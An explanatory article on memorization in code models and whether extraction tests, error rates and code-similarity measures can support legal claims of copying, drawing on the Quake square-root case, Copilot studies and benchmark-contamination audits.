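# Memorization in Code Models as Evidence for Legal and Accountability Claims

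## What must be shown when a code model repeats existing code

A code model is a language model trained on source code that writes or completes programs. Most of what these models write matches no existing file, but some does, occasionally line for line, and the matching code usually belongs to a programmer who published it with conditions on its use. Computer scientists have spent several years measuring how often this happens and studying why. Lawyers and courts have begun to ask whether it counts as copying, which the measurements were not designed to answer.

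In the best-known case, from July 2021, the programmer Armin Ronacher prompted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and posted its output, which reproduced the fast inverse square root function from the 1999 video game Quake III Arena in full, including the comments (Hanmongkolchai, 2025, *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique to Large Language Model Code*). The function estimates 1/√x, which a 3D game constantly needs to compute lighting. It treats the bits of a number as an integer, shifts them one place to the right, subtracts the result from the constant 0x5F3759DF, and improves the estimate with one step of Newton's method. Quake's source code is under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), but Copilot's output carried a different licence and the name of someone who had not written the function.

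That last detail comes from DeVault (2022), *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, a critical essay whose author discloses running a competitor to GitHub. DeVault concedes that the prompt was deliberately suggestive, since it opened with "float Q_", the beginning of the original function's declaration. Still, coincidence is a poor explanation. Chris Lomont later searched systematically for the best constant and arrived at 0x5F375A86, which differs slightly from Quake's. A programmer who worked out the trick independently would probably not arrive at Quake's constant, let alone write the same comments.

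### How a code model completes code

The developer of a code model first collects source code, much of it from public repositories, the project folders that programmers publish on sites such as GitHub. Copilot's training code ran to billions of lines, according to the complaint summarized in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), a US appeals ruling on Copilot's missing attributions. Software cuts the text into tokens, short pieces such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. At each position in the training text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that did come next becomes a little more probable. The finished model consists of those weights and contains no folder of files. A passage that appears once usually moves the weights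 only slightly, but one that appears in hundreds of files moves them the same way hundreds of times.

To complete code, the model takes a prefix, meaning whatever the programmer has already typed, and assigns probabilities to the next token. A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it to the prefix, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore a product. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write it for a prompt p and a continuation y of ℓ tokens as

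$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already produced. Products of this kind shrink fast. If every token in a fifty-token passage has probability 0.9, the model produces the exact passage about once in 200 attempts; at 0.99 per token it does so about 60% of the time. Long exact reproduction thus requires near certainty at almost every step. In prose that is unusual. In code it is less so, because syntax and convention often leave only one sensible next token.

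Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, whereas some other decoding rules draw it at random in proportion to its probability. Because greedy decoding is deterministic, the same model and prefix yield the same output each time, and a second expert can repeat the test. But the test shows only whether the model reproduces the passage, so it does not distinguish a passage the model nearly reproduced from one it had no trace of.

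### What open-source licences ask for

Open-source software has public source code and a licence that lets others use and change it on certain terms. The most common term is attribution, which requires anyone who passes on the code to keep the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence text with it. The widely used MIT licence requires that its notice "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". The BSD and Apache licences also require attribution. In addition to attribution, the GPL requires anyone who distributes a program built from GPL code to release the whole program under the same licence.

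A code model can easily reproduce code without these terms. The notice is usually at the top of a file or in a separate file, so a completion in the middle of a function is unlikely to include it. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) gives a clearer example than Quake. CodeParrot, an open code model, reproduced a reading function verbatim from a repository under the Apache licence. A programmer who accepts such a suggestion may break the licence without knowing there was one.

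Some developers try to prevent the problem by selecting training data by licence. StarCoder2 learned from permissively licensed files and files with no stated licence. Yet when Hanmongkolchai asked an instruction-following version of StarCoder2 only to write a fast inverse square root in C, the answer contained Quake's constant and sequence of operations. Comma, a smaller model trained on more strictly licensed text, produced a useless chain of variables. Most likely, StarCoder2's training data included copies of the function without the GPL notice, though Hanmongkolchai reports no search for them. Comma is also much weaker at programming in general, so its failure may not be due to its training data. Files circulate under the wrong licence often enough that the makers of Comma's dataset have a name for it, "license laundering".

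### Memorization, generalization and copying

Memorization is a model's retention of a specific training example, shown by its ability to reproduce it. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay for lawyers, gives a more exact test, under which it must be possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece of training data. Regurgitation is the output of memorized material, whether or not anyone tried to elicit it. Ronacher was evidently trying to elicit the function, but the same output would also be regurgitation if a programmer had only asked for a quick way to scale a vector.

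Generalization means producing correct or likely code from learned patterns, without depending on one particular source. Memorization and generalization overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of code models, notes that the literature defines memorization in several ways and cites work suggesting that models may need some memorization to generalize. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found both in a single sentence when they altered a language model's internal states as it completed the opening line of the first Harry Potter book, which ends "thank you very much". The word "thank" depended on the mention of the Dursleys earlier in the prompt, while "much" depended only on "thank" and "very". The model had retained part of the sentence and filled in the rest from ordinary English.

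Copying in fact is a legal finding that someone took a work from another and did not create it independently. A judge or jury reaches it by weighing all the evidence about how the particular work came to be. Two programmers who write the same function without knowledge of each other have not copied, however exact the match. Memorization is a property of a model that an experimenter can measure without any legal proceeding. A model can memorize text without giving anyone grounds for complaint. GitHub's engineers once saw Copilot suggest the full text of the GPL at the start of an empty file. The model had plainly memorized the licence, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data, but the licence is meant to be reproduced. Conversely, a court may take an interest in a passage far too short for a researcher to accept as proof of memorization.

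Whether the weights themselves are a copy in the legal sense is a separate question. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that the lawsuits over training do not raise this question, because they concern the copies that developers made while assembling their data.

### Four questions behind an accusation

Showing that a model's output matches existing code requires a source file to compare it with and a stated standard of closeness. Hanmongkolchai's experiments show why the standard matters. Without help, StarCoder2 wrote a version of Quake's square root function that read the number's bits through a pointer, as the original does, but used different variable names. When it followed instructions that another model had written as comments, it kept the same constant but used a different C construct and integer type. A text comparison would score these two outputs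 differently against the original, although they perform the same calculation.

An exact match between a model's output and a source doesn't settle whether the model would have written the same thing without that source. Stanford researchers studied a string of medical abbreviations that the model Pythia 6.9B completed word for word, though the string occurred only once in its training data. By the usual test, the model had memorized it from a single exposure. But when the researchers ran a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training reached that string, they got the same completion. Researchers use the term "counterfactual memorization" only for reproduction that disappears when the example is missing from training.

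An author who proves that an output is memorized may still be unable to prove that the model memorized it from the author's file, rather than from someone else's copy or a common ancestor. Popular code exists in many places. Programmers were discussing the Quake function on online forums in the early 2000s, before the game's developer, id Software, released the full source in 2005, and copies have multiplied since. GitHub (2021) examined 41 cases in which Copilot had recited code to the company's own staff. Every recited passage occurred in at least ten files of public code, and 35 occurred in more than a hundred.

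Responsibility for the repeated code could fall on the developer that chose the training data, the company that runs the assistant and could check its output, or the programmer who accepts the suggestion and ships it. The way the prompt was written may also affect who is responsible. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and presented pages of its articles that GPT-4 had reproduced, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model. Defenders of Copilot could make the same objection to a prompt that begins "float Q_". Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that memorization happens during training, so a clever prompt can only extract what the weights already contain. They are right about where the material was, but their argument doesn't settle how to divide responsibility for its appearing in the output.

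### Error rates, and why an accusation needs better ones

Any method for answering these questions makes mistakes. Its true positive rate is the share of real cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-cases it flags. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, used a language model to judge whether generated functions behave like functions from the training data, and checked its judgments against tests that ran both functions on the same inputs. The judge had a true positive rate of 68% at a false positive rate of 1%.

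Even with a false positive rate of 1%, how far to trust a flag depends on how common real cases are. If this judge checks 10,000 functions, of which 100 are real cases, it flags 68 of those and, by mistake, 99 of the other 9,900, so most of its flags are wrong. If 1,000 of the functions were real cases, it would flag 680 of them and make only 90 mistakes. Nobody knows in advance how common real cases are for a given model and a given author's code.

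In GitHub's study, a filter searched 453,780 real Python suggestions for overlaps of at least sixty words with the training code, counting punctuation marks as words, and found 473. GitHub estimated that about 17% of these were meaningful recitations. The rest were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, the one obvious way to use a popular library, or near-duplicates of such cases. By that estimate, most flags were wrong even though the filter wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand harmless suggestions. The labels are one team's judgement, and GitHub published the data so that others could classify it differently. Still, the result suggests that a long match is weaker evidence of memorization in code than in prose.

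Research can tolerate some matches that occur without memorization, because a study usually estimates a rate over many examples and can subtract the expected errors. Cooper and colleagues gave the language model OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and found that greedy decoding reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of them. For comparable passages written after training ended, which the model could not have memorized, the rate was 1.84%. The difference, about 5.7 percentage points, is a reasonable estimate of how much the model memorized under that test. It doesn't help the author of a particular passage, because roughly a quarter of the matches are the kind that occur without memorization, and nothing identifies which ones. When the test required fifty matching tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, which is far stronger evidence about far fewer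 passages. Researchers in the field accept missing real cases to avoid claiming false ones.

A published finding of memorization may not be strong enough to support an accusation, and this problem has already arisen in practice. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticizes a study that reported models reproducing up to 85–90% of copyrighted books. That figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled over a hundred outputs for each excerpt, whereas researchers normally require matches of fifty tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts were detailed summaries that may have revealed some of the wording. The study also lacked a negative control, meaning the same procedure run on text that the model cannot have memorized. Cooper accepts that the longest passages in the study, hundreds of consecutive words, are genuine.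 Cooper made the criticism public because current and prospective plaintiffs had been asking about the study in order to cite it.

Plaintiffs also choose their examples, and a false positive rate does not account for that choice because it applies to one test of one file. A test with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 50 of 5,000 files that the model never trained on. A company that checks its whole codebase and sues over the flagged files can include such errors among the real cases, even if it acts in good faith.

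## Extraction: drawing training code out of a model

Extraction means prompting a model to reproduce training data and checking the output against that data. It is the most direct test for memorization, and most of what researchers know about memorization in code models comes from it. Published extraction rates range from under 1% to almost 90%. Much of that spread comes from which snippets the researchers chose and how much of each they put in the prompt.

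### The basic measurement

An experimenter takes 100 consecutive tokens from a file in the training data and prompts the model with the first fifty, called the prefix. The model generates fifty more by greedy decoding, and the experimenter compares them with the suffix, the next fifty tokens in the file. If all fifty match, the snippet counts as extracted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that the fifty-fifty split is a convention. Other researchers have used 32 tokens on each side, or prefixes of up to 500. Some also accept near matches, judged by a similarity score such as BLEU, which counts the short runs of tokens that two texts share.

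Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, call this test discoverable extraction. A snippet that passes is discoverably memorized, meaning that someone who already has the beginning can get the rest. Extractable memorization is broader, because any prompt at all may draw the passage out. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* uses a definition of this kind, under which a model f has memorized a string s from its training data D if some prompt p makes s appear in the output:

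$$\exists\, p:\; s \in f(p) \;\wedge\; s \in D.$$

A single successful prompt is enough to show this kind of memorization, but failed prompts can't rule it out, however many are tried. Taken literally, the definition even covers a prompt that contains the whole passage and asks the model to repeat it. Most researchers therefore measure discoverable memorization and use it as a proxy for the broader kind.

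### One attempt or a thousand

Greedy decoding gives a yes or a no. Many commercial products sample instead, so the same prompt can produce different code each time, and the useful quantity is how often the training snippet turns up. Let p now stand for the probability of one exact continuation, the product of its token probabilities. The chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

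$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

Suppose the suffix has fifty tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.98. Then p is 0.98 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 36%, and seven samples have at least a 95% chance of including the snippet. If the mean is 0.90, p is about seventy times lower, at 0.5%. A single sample will almost certainly miss the snippet, but 1,000 samples will include it about 99% of the time.

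An experimenter with access to token probabilities can calculate the chance that the model will produce the true suffix without drawing the 1,000 samples. They feed the model the prefix and the true suffix together, then multiply the probabilities it assigned to each suffix token. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 Wikipedia passages by also drawing 1,000 samples for each from the model Pythia 6.9B, and the two methods agreed. An outsider who sees only a commercial assistant's text has to sample.

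Greedy decoding can reproduce passages that sampling usually misses, and the reverse also happens. If every token in a long passage has probability 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time because it always picks the likeliest token, while a single sample nearly always misses it. Hayes and colleagues found the opposite case in Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding matched a training passage for 36 tokens, then diverged because the true next token ranked second, but sampling produced the full passage 16.2% of the time. An expert who reports that a model "reproduced" some code, or failed to, should therefore give the decoding rule and the number of attempts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* notes that one exact fifty-token match may come with hundreds of outputs that do not match exactly, though many of those are near-verbatim copies.

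### The first measurements on code

Two studies presented at the same software engineering conference in 2024 set the pattern for later work. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* examined CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). The researchers had the model generate 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens, given only the marker that opens a text. They then used a duplicate-code detector to find matching runs of at least six identical lines in the outputs and the training files. They found 40,125 distinct snippets, and about 57% of the outputs contained at least one.

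In a hand-sorted sample of 381 snippets, 216 included licence or copyright text and 129 included import statements, the lines at the top of a file that load libraries. When the prompt was instead the first line of a function from an unseen file, which is closer to how a programmer uses such a tool, snippets with error-handling code rose from 9 to 32 and snippets with method calls from 25 to 60. Sampling 5,000 outputs yielded 14,645 distinct snippets, and sampling 20,000 yielded 2.7 times as many.

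The six-line rule is the weak point. Six identical lines of common imports are poor evidence that any particular file was the source, and the researchers did not compare CodeParrot with a model that had never seen the files. CodeParrot is also not much like a current assistant. It solved under 4% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) tested whether models would complete specific code chosen in advance. They collected Python files with at least five copies on GitHub and took random spans of 150 tokens from them. They gave the first 100 tokens of each span to CodeGen-2B-Mono, a Python model from Salesforce, and kept 1,000 spans whose last 50 tokens it completed exactly. They then prompted many models with only the middle 50 tokens of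 each span. CodeGen-Mono-16B, the largest, completed 47% of the spans.

That number is a share of snippets from files known to be duplicated, and a smaller model of the same family had already completed every one of those snippets. It doesn't measure how much of its training code a model will reproduce. For several of the models, the researchers had no list of training files, so they assumed that widely copied GitHub code was included.

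The extraction rate for each type of code may matter more to an accuser than the overall rate. CodeGen-Mono-16B completed 93 of 135 dictionaries and other listings of data, but only 296 of 679 snippets of ordinary program logic. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that a list of particular values gives a model little to generalize from, so the model must memorize the list to complete it. If so, a matching table of arbitrary numbers is better evidence of memorization than a matching loop, just as Quake's constant is better evidence than the variable names around it.

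### Training after the first training

Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, training it further on a smaller, specialized collection. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) tested how fine-tuning affects memorized code. They chose 1,000 Java snippets with more than three duplicates in StarCoder2's training data and prompted the model with 250 tokens of each. The 15-billion-parameter version completed 54.9% of the snippets before fine-tuning and 23.5% after three passes over 20,000 other Java files. Completion of licence texts fell most. With 100-token prompts, it dropped from 76% to 12%, compared with a drop from 81% to 29% for data listings.

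An author who tests the current release of an assistant may find nothing, even though the release that a programmer used last year would have reproduced the code. To support a claim about past output, the author needs to test the version that produced it.

Fine-tuning also makes models memorize new material. For *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (December 2025), Catal, Rani and Gall fine-tuned six code models on 25 Python repositories created after the newest of those models was released. They tested 3,000 snippets, drew five samples for each prompt, and discarded any snippet that a model could already complete before fine-tuning. Licence texts were memorized most often by a wide margin, but they made up only 0.7% of the snippets, about 21, which is too few for a reliable rate. Among types of program code, import statements were memorized most often, followed by control flow (the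 code that decides what a program does next), which was mostly reproduced in close but inexact copies.

The odds of memorization rose with how often a snippet occurred (an odds ratio of 3.17 across the broad types of snippet and 8.91 within program code, where 1 would mean no effect). They fell with complexity, measured by how poorly the snippet compresses (0.60 and 0.38, respectively). This weakens extraction as proof of copying, because common, simple code is also the code two programmers are most likely to write independently. It also seems hard to reconcile with Al-Kaswan and colleagues' account of data listings, unless those listings are repetitive enough to compress well.

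After fine-tuning, many developers train the model on human preferences. In the usual method, people rate completions, a separate reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the code model then learns to write code that scores well. Newer methods drop the reward model and train the code model directly on the rated completions. In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) compared memorization under the two approaches, using Python examples that another model had written for the study. They counted an example as memorized only if the model's output came within a 10% edit distance of the original and a control model that had not seen the example did not come that close.

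Plain fine-tuning on the examples led the model to memorize 17.6% of them, compared with 0.9% when the same examples were used only to train the reward model. With direct preference training, the rates were 18.2% and 19.5% in two sizes of Google's Gemma model. The low rate with a reward model makes sense, since the code model receives only a score and never trains on the rated text itself. Preference training also did not reliably erase earlier memories. Of 319 examples memorized during fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% were still memorized afterwards. A developer's admission that some code was "in the training data" is therefore of little use in judging how likely the model is to regurgitate it, unless we also know the stage at which the code was used.

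### Duplication and size

The fine-tuning experiment by Salerno and colleagues shows the effect of duplication most clearly, because they knew how many times each 300-token sample occurred in their 20,000 files. They also tested the models before fine-tuning, when the models had not yet trained on those files. The table shows the share of snippets that the models completed exactly from a 100-token prompt.

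| Copies in the fine-tuning files | 3B model, before | 3B model, after | 15B model, before | 15B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 26.3% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 60.9% |

A second copy of a snippet made the success rate almost five times as high in both models. For a snippet that existed only once, three passes of training raised the rate by 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points, and the rate before training was already a third to a half of the rate after it. Someone whose file exists in only one place will therefore probably fail to extract it, and if they succeed, others can object that the model might have produced the code without training on it. A developer whose code has been widely copied will succeed far more often but will struggle to show whose copy the model learned from.

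Removing duplicate files from training data does not necessarily prevent extraction. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested two versions of the Pythia models on prose, one trained on the original data and one on data without duplicate documents. The largest model completed 72.8% of the test passages when trained on the original data and 71.8% when trained on the deduplicated data. One likely reason is that the same passage, such as a licence header, can appear in files that otherwise differ. Developers that say they deduplicated their data should specify whether they removed duplicate files or duplicate passages.

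Larger models generally memorize more. In the test by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, the four sizes of CodeGen-Mono, from 350 million to 16 billion parameters, completed 10%, 30%, 38% and 47% of the snippets. Extra Python training had a similar effect. CodeGen-Multi-16B, which had not gone through the final round of it, completed 30%, compared with 47% for CodeGen-Mono at the same size. Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more vulnerable when the data comes from fine-tuning. Their numbers support this only for snippets with more than three copies, where the 3B model gained 37 points and the 15B model 31. In the other three rows of their table, the larger model gained more.

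### Deployed models in 2026

The models in these experiments were open, and their makers had published at least some of the training data. Makers of commercial assistants mostly do not publish theirs, so researchers have to test those models less directly. The most striking results come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, each paired with the fix that a human programmer wrote, known as the gold patch. The bugs, fixes and surrounding discussion have been public for years.

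OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For every task, GPT-5 questioned each model over fifteen turns, and a judge model graded how much specific detail the replies contained that the questions had not supplied. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could leak them, another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and OpenAI staff read the cases it published. All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the task description for certain tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

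The published examples vary in strength. Gemini received only a task's identifier and wrote out a fix to the username check in Django, a web framework, with the correct line numbers. The changed characters are a standard correction, but nobody can work out line numbers from an identifier. Claude reproduced a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The fix deleted that code, so the same lines appeared in earlier copies of Astropy's source. The match therefore shows that Claude had memorized part of the project, but not necessarily that it was trained on the benchmark or the fix. GPT-5.2 wrote a two-line check after receiving a hint about the bug, and a competent programmer might have written something close to it from the hint alone. OpenAI does not report what share of the tasks each model could recall. The same audit found fewer and milder cases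 on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and no complete verbatim fix.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, do give a rate for four other models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Human experts revealed each bug report piece by piece to a model that had no access to the project's files, and noted when it produced task-specific details they had not yet shown it. Each model did so on over 65% of the tasks, and produced concrete patch lines or details of the hidden tests on over 18%. The larger figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which familiarity with a popular project could explain.

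The second experiment by Chen and colleagues is more informative because it has a control. They disguised the projects by renaming, reordering and rewriting code without changing what it did, and success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise did not lower success rates on tasks created after the models' release, so it had not simply made the work harder. The models had been relying partly on their familiarity with the original code.

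A model that can recite a patch when questioned may still usually write its own during ordinary work. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a separate benchmark for coding agents, compared the agents' successful solutions with the human-written changes for its refactoring and test-writing tasks. The similarity was well below what copying would produce. This does not contradict OpenAI's result, because the tasks differ, and *SWE Atlas* states that its comparison cannot rule out memorization.

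### Does the prompt do the work?

When an extraction is used as evidence against developers, they often answer that the prompt supplied the output. This is true when the prompt contains the text to be repeated. Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it, and it succeeded at the same rate on both. A prompt can also supply the output in ways that are harder to spot. An earlier method automatically searched for a prompt that would elicit a given sentence, and counted the sentence as memorized if the prompt was shorter. With Llama 2 13B, the method found such prompts for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

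Their remedy is to use negative controls that match the suspect passage in source, format and length. A passage counts as memorized only if its score, usually its generation probability, stands out from theirs. With N controls, the test computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as the suspect passage}}{N+1}.$$

If one of 999 controls scores at least as high as the suspect passage, the p-value is 2/1000, or 0.2%. With 99 controls it cannot fall below 1%, so a stricter standard needs more controls. Calling a passage memorized only when the p-value is at most 1% keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%. If the prompt, rather than memorization, causes the high score, it raises the controls' scores too, and the suspect passage no longer stands out.

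Good controls are hard to find for code. A function published after a model's training ended may contain lines that its author copied from an older project, and the model may have memorized those lines. Such contamination raises the threshold for detecting memorization, so the test misses real cases. For an accusation, that is a safer error than a false positive.

Experiments on code show that a model's success at reproducing training snippets depends partly on the prompt. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues halved the prompt, CodeGen-2B-Mono completed only 30% of the snippets it had previously completed in full. Salerno and colleagues found that lengthening the prompt from 100 to 250 tokens raised the fine-tuned StarCoder2-15B's success rate on their most duplicated snippets from 61% to 89%. But the rate for the version that had not trained on those files also rose, from 30% to 41%. Roughly eleven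 of the 28 points therefore came from the longer prompt making the next lines easier to predict or easier to recall from other files. To address this problem, Pappu and colleagues excluded targets shorter than ten tokens and targets that closely resembled the prompt from the start.

The objection weakens as the output grows relative to the prompt. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorized most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, given only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, deterministically generated almost the entire novel, which those few words could not have supplied. On a smaller scale, CodeParrot produced licence texts and functions from an opening marker alone, so the prompt had not supplied them either.

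### What a failed extraction shows

Al-Kaswan and colleagues and Catal and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds on memorization. Extraction tests are likely to miss some memorized code, because the experimenter may use the wrong prompt or stop after one attempt, and later training may have made the passage harder to extract. A check for exact text also misses a copy with renamed variables.

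Experiments on books show how much memorized text an extraction test can miss. In their 2026 work on controls, Cooper and colleagues scored every passage of *The Da Vinci Code* under Llama 3.1 70B and compared the scores with those from a recent book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but an experimenter allowed 100,000 attempts per passage would extract only 12.3% of it word for word. Some passages near the memorization threshold for such books have a probability of about 10⁻²¹. Producing one with 95% confidence would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for passages that both stand out from the controls and appear within a realistic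 number of attempts. This definition is much narrower than the any-prompt definition and closer to what a user of an assistant could encounter.

A failed extraction therefore does not prove a developer's claim that a file was absent from its training data or an accuser's claim that it was present, because extraction can fail in either case.

Calling an extraction rate a "lower bound" also assumes that every successful match is memorization of the code under test, and this is often untrue. Meeus and colleagues found near-verbatim completions for 1.6% of one set of Python functions, but a checkpoint from before the model trained on that set already produced them for 1.2%. In the StarCoder2 experiment, the untuned models completed 25% to 30% of the most duplicated snippets from files they had not trained on, although near-duplicates of StarCoder2's training data had been removed from those files.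 Salerno and colleagues found that 107 of 120 successes by the 3B model in the group with three copies were licence texts. The model had probably memorized them from other files that carried the same licence.

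## Measuring how close an output is to a source

An extraction test ends by comparing the model's output with a file. An exact match is easy to judge, but often the two agree only in part, and the tester has to decide how much they can differ and still count as a match. Software engineers had this problem long before code models existed, because programmers copy and edit code, and students do the same with each other's homework. Most of the measures in use come from their work on this problem, and one comes from machine translation.

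### Four types of clone

Researchers who study duplicated code call similar fragments clones and distinguish four types. A Type I clone is identical to its original apart from layout and comments. In a Type II clone, the names of variables and functions differ as well. In a Type III clone, someone has also changed, added or removed statements. A Type IV clone does the same job in different syntax and may share no text with the original.

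A long Type I clone is hard to explain without copying, but any two correct functions for sorting a list are Type IV clones, whoever wrote them. The more an output differs from a suspected source, the weaker their similarity is as evidence of where the output came from.

### One function, edited twice

The following Python function adds up and counts the prices above a limit, and works out how far the highest price exceeds that limit.

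```python
def summarize(prices, limit):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price > limit:
            total += price
            count += 1
    top = max(prices)
    spread = top - limit
    return total, count, spread
```

If a model outputs this function with the same function name but every variable renamed, so that `prices` becomes `values`, `total` becomes `acc` and so on, the output is a Type II clone. If a second output uses the new names and also moves the line that finds the maximum to the top of the body, it is a Type III clone, because moving a line amounts to removing it in one place and adding it in another. The second version still returns the same result for any list of prices.

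The function has 47 tokens, counting each name, number, operator and punctuation mark as one token and ignoring line breaks and indentation. The renaming changes 19 of them. An exact-match test does not match either output to the source, and it would also miss an output that only added a comment. The longest common substring, which is the longest unbroken run of tokens that occurs in both texts, is three tokens long for either output, for example `= max (`, because renamed variables break up the matching text.

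Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the source and subtracting the result from one gives a similarity score. Renaming takes 19 replacements, so the score is 1 − 19/47, or 60%. Moving the line adds ten edits, and the score falls to 38%. A harmless move lowers the score this much because edit distance has no operation for moving a block.

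BLEU, which researchers built to grade machine translation, takes the runs of one, two, three and four tokens in the output and works out what share of each also occurs in the source. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. For the renamed function it is

$$\left(\tfrac{28}{47}\cdot\tfrac{10}{46}\cdot\tfrac{3}{45}\cdot\tfrac{0}{44}\right)^{1/4} = 0,$$

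because no run of four tokens survives. Many programs smooth away such zeros, and one common rule gives 0.13 instead. Either figure is far below 0.75, the customary threshold for a near-verbatim match. The moved line changes nothing further, since renamed variables already separate it from its neighbours.

JPlag and MOSS, two plagiarism detectors from university teaching, discard names before comparing programs. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. JPlag converts each program into a sequence of syntactic tokens, finds the runs that two sequences have in common, ignores runs below a minimum length, and reports the fraction of tokens that the remaining runs cover. MOSS turns every run of a fixed length into a number, keeps a selection of these numbers as the program's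 fingerprints, and compares the fingerprints of the two programs.

A simplified version of this scheme might use one token for each assignment, call and return, and one for each start and end of a function, loop or condition. The example then shrinks to 14 tokens, and renaming changes none of them, so the score is 100%. After the move, the longest shared run is nine tokens. The score would be zero with JPlag's default minimum for Python, which is twelve tokens, and 64% with a minimum of nine. If a MOSS-style detector used runs of five tokens and kept them all, half the runs would still match. Moving one line in a thousand-line file would hardly affect any of these scores, so token detectors are much less reliable on single functions than on whole programs.

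Structural measures use a parser to turn a program into a tree of statements and expressions. CodeBLEU combines BLEU-style overlap with the shares of subtrees and data-flow links that two programs have in common. Data-flow links record which values are used to compute which others. Renaming affects neither share. Moving the line changes only the subtrees that enclose the whole body, and about nine in ten subtrees still match. The data flow is also unchanged, because the moved line still reads the list and its result is still used in the subtraction. CodeBLEU's own data-flow score may drop anyway, since it numbers variables in the order they appear.

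| Measure | Variables renamed | Renamed and one line moved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | no | no |
| Longest common substring | 3 of 47 tokens | 3 of 47 tokens |
| Edit similarity | 60% | 38% |
| BLEU without smoothing | 0 | 0 |
| Fingerprints (simplified, runs of five) | 100% | 50% |
| Token runs (simplified, minimum of twelve) | 100% | 0% |
| Matching subtrees | 100% | about 90% |
| Data-flow links | 100% | 100% |

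An expert who picked a measure after seeing the output could therefore put the second clone anywhere between 0 and 100%.

According to *Same Same But Different* (2025), plagiarism detectors such as MOSS and JPlag withstand renaming but not more advanced restructuring. The paper presents Nocte, a framework meant to make token-based detectors resistant to refactoring, which changes a program's structure but not its behaviour. Such detectors usually take their tokens directly from the parsed code, but Nocte first transforms every program into a graph. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) tests a method that normalizes token sequences to counter inserted statements. With it, JPlag's median similarity for plagiarized Java assignments rose to between 97% and 100%. The method worked only partly for C++, where the median reached 39% to 43%.

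Large-scale tests support the example. Meeus and colleagues ran training functions and a model's versions of them on the same inputs, and 92.2% of the versions that behaved like the original scored below the BLEU threshold. Of the versions above the threshold, 66.9% did not behave like the original, and many of these shared its boilerplate or documentation but not its logic.

### What a threshold means

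Meeus and colleagues took the 0.75 threshold from earlier work on memorization in language models, where it marks a close but inexact match. No experiment established it as the point where copying begins. Other researchers use different thresholds, and Moumoula and colleagues report that no agreed threshold separates copied code from independently written code.

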